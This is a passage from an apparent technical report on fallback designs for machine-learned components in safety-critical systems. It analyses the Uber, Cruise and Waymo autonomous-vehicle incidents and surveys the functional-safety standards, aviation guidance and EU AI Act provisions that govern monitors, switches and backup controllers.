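Of the two usual fallbacks, stopping in the lane also needs less information than pulling over. It takes little more than working brakes. To pull over, the car has to know where the edge of the road is and whether the way there is clear, so it depends on the same sensors, maps and models that may have caused the problem.

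### Tempe, 2018: one second without emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table condenses the second-by-second record from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

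| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's view of the pedestrian | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | By turns an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
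| 0.2 | 40.5 | The same | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The same | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber defined an emergency as one in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it began one second of "action suppression", during which it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over in the meantime. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. As with a monitor that waits for a second rejection, reducing false alarms delayed the response, and a car travelling at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second.

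During that second the car stayed in its lane and slowed by less than 3 mph, apparently because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. It did not warn the operator until the second was over. A technical analysis that Cruise (2024) released after a later crash cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expected. The delay was therefore useful only if the operator had already seen the pedestrian.

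After the one-second suppression, the car would brake hard only if braking within the two limits could now prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Suppression began only when braking within the limits was already insufficient, and the car then drove on for another second, so hard braking could follow only if the hazard had moved or the first estimate had been wrong.

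The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When suppression began, the pedestrian was about 22 metres ahead, and stopping within Uber's limits would have taken about 40 metres. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A slower car would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

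The delay was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it, and would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been attentive. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

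The software had also lost more than four seconds before suppression began. It did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing this way. In a simulation with Uber's later software, the car recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact, and avoided the crash.

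The car already had a conventional fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

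The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in a system that still makes many errors. It objected that Uber had combined this delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and had removed other layers of protection. After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then eliminated it, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result doesn't show how many false alarms the cars would have had at 45 mph.

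### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

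Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. According to its analysis, which Cruise published with some passages blacked out, the fallback went wrong in four steps:

1. The collision detector registered an impact. To work out which part of the car had been hit, it used the position of the object that the car had been tracking just beforehand.
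2. The pedestrian was lying too close to the car for its laser scanners to see much of her. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the detector placed her at the side of the car.
3. The software classed a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. It chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another.

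The fallback ran as designed, but the software had the location of the impact wrong. Failure to recognise a person was not the cause, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. The car would have stayed still if the software had correctly classified the collision as frontal, and probably also if its map had been correct.

Cruise also had a separate ladder of fallbacks for faults in the car itself:

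| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, with stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Slows gradually and steers clear of high-risk places such as intersections |
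| 5 | The whole main driving system has failed | Stops quickly in its lane |

The less the car can do, the simpler its fallback becomes. This works for faults that the car can detect. But after the collision, the software detected no error in its model of the scene, so it attempted a manoeuvre that required an accurate model.

This ladder eventually ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back the car, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software put the car into a degraded state. Exponent says the car then stopped immediately. Koopman argues that it stopped gradually, which fits the timing, because the car took another three seconds to stop and hard braking from 7.7 mph takes about half a second. The wheel-speed check still helped, because without it the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The check used evidence that did not depend on the laser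 scanners' mistake, although it never identified the person.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian and then lost her. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

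Comparing the harms also favours waiting. Suppose dragging someone does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane until a person has checked under the car. Pulling over without a check after an impact is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. An estimate that low is hard to justify when the car has just hit something that might be a person.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and said that the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this case. Cruise also stressed that the Nissan had caused the accident, and Exponent thought that a human driver in the taxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too. These points are a fair defence of the first impact, but not of the car's second movement. Koopman notes that the car would have avoided even the first impact if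 it had responded as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. Cruise later expressed deep regret for its failures in responding to the accident.

### San Francisco, 2025: a backlog of requests for confirmation

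Waymo's taxis did ask people for confirmation when they were unsure, but this caused some of them to block traffic when a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

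Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion on already overloaded streets.

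A small rise in requests for remote help can create a backlog. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. If a power cut raises the number to 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Each waiting car may hold up the traffic behind it, including other taxis.

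Tests of a single car would not reveal the problem of many cars needing help at once. It is reasonable for one car to wait a few seconds at a dark junction. If each of 1,000 cars needed help 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, about ten would be waiting at any moment, and there would practically never be as many as 50. But a power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. The cars also share software, so they tend to hesitate in the same situations. Shared weaknesses also undermine voting among similar models, but here they cause many cars to fall back at once.

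As the power cut went on and city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was also a fallback for the whole fleet, but people chose and coordinated it based on conditions across the city, whereas each waiting car had been responding only to its own junction.

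Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's team and update its training for emergency services.

The first change addresses the cause of the backlog. A dark signal alone could mean a broken lamp or a camera that has missed the light, but news of a regional power cut makes the explanation much clearer. In the example above, reducing the requests from 25 to 20 a minute would stop the backlog from growing, but people would check fewer decisions. If the new software is wrong about a certain kind of junction, every car may make the same mistake there.

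Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how long the waits lasted or in what share of requests the car's own plan was correct, so outsiders can't tell how many of the checks were false alarms. Its decision to relax the checks suggests that it considered many of them unnecessary.

Requiring remote confirmation suits Cruise's situation better than Waymo's. Collisions with possible pedestrians are rare, and a wrong move can be catastrophic, so a remote team should be able to check each one. Dark traffic signals are common during a power cut, and a car that waits at every one does harm even if it would have crossed safely. If a company requires confirmation for both, it can at least answer requests about collisions first.

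### The case for stopping

Stopping would have been safer in two of these incidents. In Tempe, earlier and harder braking would have reduced the harm or prevented the crash. The Cruise taxi had already stopped, and it would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed where it was. Standing still caused the trouble only in the power cut, and Waymo described the result as congestion.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, found similar evidence when it investigated Cruise cars that had become immobilised. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), none of the cases it reviewed led to a crash or an injury. It added that the risk depends heavily on where the car is and whether its hazard lights make it easy to see. A taxi stopped just beyond a bend on a fast road could cause a fatal crash, though on a quiet street it would only be a nuisance.

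Robotaxis can also cause harm without crashing. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had already caused tension with San Francisco by obstructing traffic and emergency crews. If a stopped taxi delays an ambulance, the patient may suffer, but a regulator's count of collisions would not include that harm.

Braking suddenly can also cause a crash. In the same investigation, NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise cars and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software because it could brake unexpectedly, for example when it wrongly predicted the path of someone following close behind. This gives some support to Uber's worry about false alarms, which can make a car brake for a hazard that doesn't exist.

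Ten crashes in 7,632 hard stops is about one in 760. This ratio doesn't measure how often braking fails as a fallback, because NHTSA selected the events by how sharply the cars slowed, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Some of those stops may have prevented worse crashes.

The finding that no immobilised car caused a crash can't be turned into a rate either, because NHTSA's summary doesn't include the number of cases reviewed. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% if there were 100 cases, but would probably be below 0.03% if there were 10,000.

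News reports are even less useful for calculating a failure rate, because they seldom cover a car that stops safely and drives on a minute later. To calculate one, a company would have to log every fallback, including the uneventful ones, and record where the car stopped, how long it stayed there and whom it delayed or endangered.

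## What standards and laws require of fallbacks

Very few laws specify what engineers must do when a system can't use a learned component's output. Among the main documents on AI fallbacks, only the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, and its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The others are voluntary standards and official guidance.

Voluntary standards still matter in practice. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, the UK authorities can require a company to demonstrate that its product is safe. Companies using established technology normally do this by conforming to standards. Developers build learned models by methods very different from those the standards recommend, so a company using AI often can't show conformity and has to make its own safety argument.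 The IET warns that following its guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

### Moving the safety requirement off the model

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for systems whose malfunction could hurt someone. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Engineers give each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A higher level means stricter design rules, more testing and usually more redundancy. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an airliner's electronic flight controls. Cars have a similar scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and functions with no safety role need only ordinary quality management.

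Learned models fit this scheme badly. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends each one. By that measure, only about a quarter of the verification methods apply to a component that engineers can't interpret, even if it has a complete specification. About half apply if they can interpret it but have no specification. A neural network that detects pedestrians is neither interpretable nor completely specified.

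One proposed remedy is a "safety envelope", which works when the safety requirement is simpler than the full task. A car needs a learned model to recognise a pedestrian, but to avoid a collision it may only need to know that something is there. For safety, the car therefore relies on a conventional program that can detect objects of any kind. This causes more false alarms, since a car that avoids every object will also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

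*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes how a safety requirement can move from a learned model to a monitor. If the model performs a function rated ASIL D, engineers can add a monitor, developed to ASIL D, that stops the software or sends a fixed safe value when it detects danger. They can then treat the model as a component with no safety role, provided the monitor is sufficiently independent of it. They also have to find and remove single causes that could disable both, and failures that could spread from one to the other.

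In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) advise designers, as a general strategy, to look first for an architecture that needs little trust in the model. Proving that a capable neural network is safe is very hard, and the constraints that would make a proof possible also make the network less useful. They describe two ways to add a model to an existing plant.

In the first case, the plant already has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The designers add a model and a monitor, and keep the old controller as a fallback. If the model goes wrong, the old controller takes over before the plant gets close to a shutdown. If the fallback fails too, the safety function still acts, so Winther and Fredriksen regard the model's errors as a reliability problem.

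In the second, the old controller was the only protection. The designers then have to support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the system safe from that point on.
3. Neither the model nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

None of these claims requires the model to be correct, so engineers could replace the model without redoing the proof, as with Simplex. They could even let it keep learning while in service.

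The monitor in the first design has to do more than Winther and Fredriksen suggest, because a safety function can also fail. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. With the old controller, the plant needed it once in ten years, which gives one accident in 10,000 years. If a model triggers it every month, there is one accident in about 83 years, so the model's reliability affects the plant's safety. To restore the old level of safety, the monitor and the old controller would have to handle more than 99% of the model's dangerous errors before the safety function had to act.

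### The international report on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international document on the subject. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. It notes that established functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

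According to TR 5469, a robust architecture is better than improving the quality of the AI alone. It describes three architectures that designers can combine: a back-up function without AI, a supervisor that keeps the model's actions within safe limits, and several models whose outputs the system votes on or combines. The back-up may be "suboptimal", which matches the second assumption behind the safety switch. The examples are an alternative controller (a conventional fallback) and a "failsafe null action" such as switching off the power (a fixed safe value). They don't include the last-good value, although industrial controllers have offered it for decades.

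The advice on monitors is more detailed. Developers should consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system does after a detection. The monitor may be a learned model if the developers justify its independence from the model it monitors. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. In a system with inertia, like the pendulum, the monitor also has to act while the system can still reach a safe state. The clauses on switching contain no rule for switching back, the part of the A330's design that failed on Flight 72.

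A person can also be the supervisor, though TR 5469 warns that this sometimes adds risk. In its example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice. The driver doesn't see the ice, can't understand why the car slowed down, and takes over.

#### How much a model affects the safety function

TR 5469 also gives an example classification of models by how closely they are involved in safety. Level A covers models inside the safety-related system, and level B covers models that engineers use only while developing it. At level C, the model is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs the safety function. At level D, the model is isolated and its behaviour is controlled so that it cannot affect the safety function. A hypervisor can isolate the model, as on the pendulum and the rover.

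At level D, engineers can apply existing safety concepts to any kind of model, and the model may keep learning in service. At level C, the model has to stop learning before it goes into service, and TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for the models that are hardest to verify.

This conflicts with the hope that a plant's controller could keep learning behind a fallback. A learned controller whose mistakes trigger the safety function changes how often the plant needs that function, which is the report's example of level C. Winther and Fredriksen's continuously learning controller would therefore qualify for level D only if its designers could show that it had no such effect.

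The same difficulty arises in a recent warning system for refuelling ships with hydrogen, designed by Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Learned models estimate the rate of a leak and predict where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air. A conventional emergency shutdown triggers at that concentration, whatever the models predict. Flehmig and colleagues class their system as level D and leave out a separate back-up for the models, because the shutdown doesn't depend on them.

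The design looks sound, since a wrong forecast can't block the shutdown. But the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, and by the report's example that use is level C. The line between levels C and D probably needs a clearer rule, especially as a developer has good reasons to prefer level D.

#### Successors and the standard for cars

A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements. According to BSI, industries find it difficult to adopt AI because existing standards don't fully cover it. The first part's scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, according to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described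 TS 22440 as a committee draft.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements for conformity, so a manufacturer can claim to meet it, but it is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. Its clause on architecture gives examples of protective measures. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has registered a project on general requirements for a new series under the same number.

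### Aircraft and industrial plants

Aviation has a standard for this kind of switch, ASTM International's F3269. It covers aircraft functions too complex to verify fully, whether or not they use machine learning. Winther and Fredriksen describe its method, run-time assurance, as an alternative to assurance at design time. The developer shows that the aircraft will detect in flight when the complex function goes wrong and will recover, instead of proving beforehand that the function is correct.

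The 2021 edition surrounds the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These parts need the assurance that the complex function lacks. The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work, and the recovery function has to be able to keep the aircraft within its safe limits after it takes over. This design is the Simplex architecture. The standard is voluntary, but an aviation authority can accept it as a way to meet binding rules.

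In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first asks developers for evidence about the model, including its training data, its learning process and how well people can understand its outputs. Developers also have to monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. If the remaining risk is still too high, they add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the learned part and hands over to a traditional back-up. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications.

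The two approaches suit different functions. F3269 works when a simple recovery exists, such as climbing away from the ground. If a learned model is the only way to find the runway in a camera image, a switch has no equivalent fallback, so evidence about the model is necessary.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published guidance for industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise operators to build in failsafes so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to add AI failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

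The warning about skills applies to any fallback that relies on people. If operators at a water plant took manual control every week before the model was installed and now do so once a year, they may become less able to do it even though the written procedure hasn't changed. Regular practice would help, much as the alternating days in the Trane trials kept testing the old cooling rules. People are also too slow to act as the fallback in some systems. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, which requires automatic protection.

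### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows developers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A developer who achieves the required robustness another way does not need a fallback.

Article 14 goes further by addressing people's ability to interrupt certain high-risk systems in a safe state, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes. The article mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This is straightforward for a fail-safe machine but much harder for a fail-operational one, which needs a controller to halt safely.

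The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

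A good fallback may affect whether a model falls under Article 15. The Act treats a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Suppose a learned controller runs a district's heating and an independent conventional system prevents dangerous pressure. The operator could argue that the model only saves fuel and that its failure would endanger nobody. If that argument succeeds, the model is exempt from the high-risk duties because of its fallback, and the exemption depends on whether the conventional system really is independent.

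### What the protective parts have to achieve

A safety requirement stays just as strict when it moves from the model to the protection around it. Suppose a plant may have at most one accident in 1,000 years and its model sends ten dangerous commands a year. The protection may then fail at most once in 10,000 dangerous commands. The table shows one way to divide this allowed failure rate.

| What goes wrong | How often, per dangerous command | Accidents per 1,000 years |
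|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the error | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Switch fails to act | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Fallback fails | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| One cause disables the protection as the model fails | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 |

If the designers instead use a monitor that catches 90% of errors, like the one in the break-even example, the plant will have about one accident a year, however good the fallback is. Most of the monitors tested on classifiers caught a smaller share of errors.

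Testing alone can hardly show that a monitor misses only one dangerous error in 20,000, because engineers would need to test it on about 60,000 independent examples of such errors, with no misses, to be 95% confident. Winther and Fredriksen make the same point about software in general, citing work from the early 1990s. The argument therefore works best with a monitor simple enough to prove correct, such as a check on whether the rover has room to stop. If the monitor has to judge whether a camera image is trustworthy, showing that it is reliable is as much a problem as it was for the model, and no standard has solved that problem for either.

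### Shared sensors and power

In the fourth row of the table, if one in a hundred of the model's dangerous commands comes from a fault that also disables the protection, the plant will have an accident about every ten years, and a better fallback would make almost no difference.

A shared sensor is more dangerous in some designs than in others. In the hydrogen system, the models and the emergency shutdown can use the same readings. If a sensor reads too low, the shutdown may fail, with or without the models. The faulty sensor doesn't cause a leak, so the two would coincide only by chance.

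If a model controls a boiler and the thermometer sticks at a low reading, the model will heat the water more, and a monitor that reads the same thermometer won't detect the overheating. The monitor therefore needs its own thermometer, preferably of a different type.

The monitor and the model can share a power supply without much risk if losing power produces the safe state, as when a spring closes a gas valve. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a supply that still works when the first one fails.

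The fallback can also depend on something less obvious, such as radar frequencies. A clash between frequencies was one reason Volvo's emergency braking was kept switched off in Tempe, and checking only sensors and power supplies would not have found it.

TR 5469 recommends reducing shared failures through diversity, such as different development teams, training data, hardware and sensors. It suggests using simulation to show that redundant neural networks have no common causes of failure. That seems too optimistic, because a simulation reveals only the failures that its designers thought to include. Airbus's tests missed the A330's two spikes for the same reason.

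### How fast the switch has to be

No single time limit could cover all these systems, because a pendulum can fall in less than a second and a building takes hours to cool. A standard can still require engineers to work out the limit for their own system and prove that they meet it. ISO 26262 does this for cars with its "fault-tolerant time interval", which runs from when a fault occurs to when it could cause a hazardous event if nothing intervened. The system must detect the fault and respond within that interval. IEC 61508 uses a similar limit, the process safety time. Neither standard specifies a duration, but both produce a requirement that engineers can measure.

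The documents written specifically for AI are vaguer about timing. TR 5469's clauses on detection and switching set no time limit and don't require anyone else to set one. Elsewhere it suggests testing a stopping function repeatedly on site to show statistically that the relevant measurements stay within a predefined limit. Article 15 and the December 2025 guidance for plants set no times either. F3269 bases the switch on what the recovery function can still achieve, so each developer has to calculate the time. Winther and Fredriksen consider the speed of the process the key question for a plant without a separate safety function, because a fast process may leave no time to switch.

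The steam-heated tank from the lost-command example shows how such a calculation works. If the model fails during warm-up with the valve fully open, the water boils after about 18 minutes. If the monitor checks the tank every five minutes and an operator needs ten minutes to reach and close the valve, the valve closes after 15 minutes in the worst case, about three minutes before the water would boil. If the designers make the monitor wait for a second rejection to reduce false alarms, the worst case becomes 20 minutes and the water boils. They would then have to make the monitor check more often or let the switch close the valve itself.
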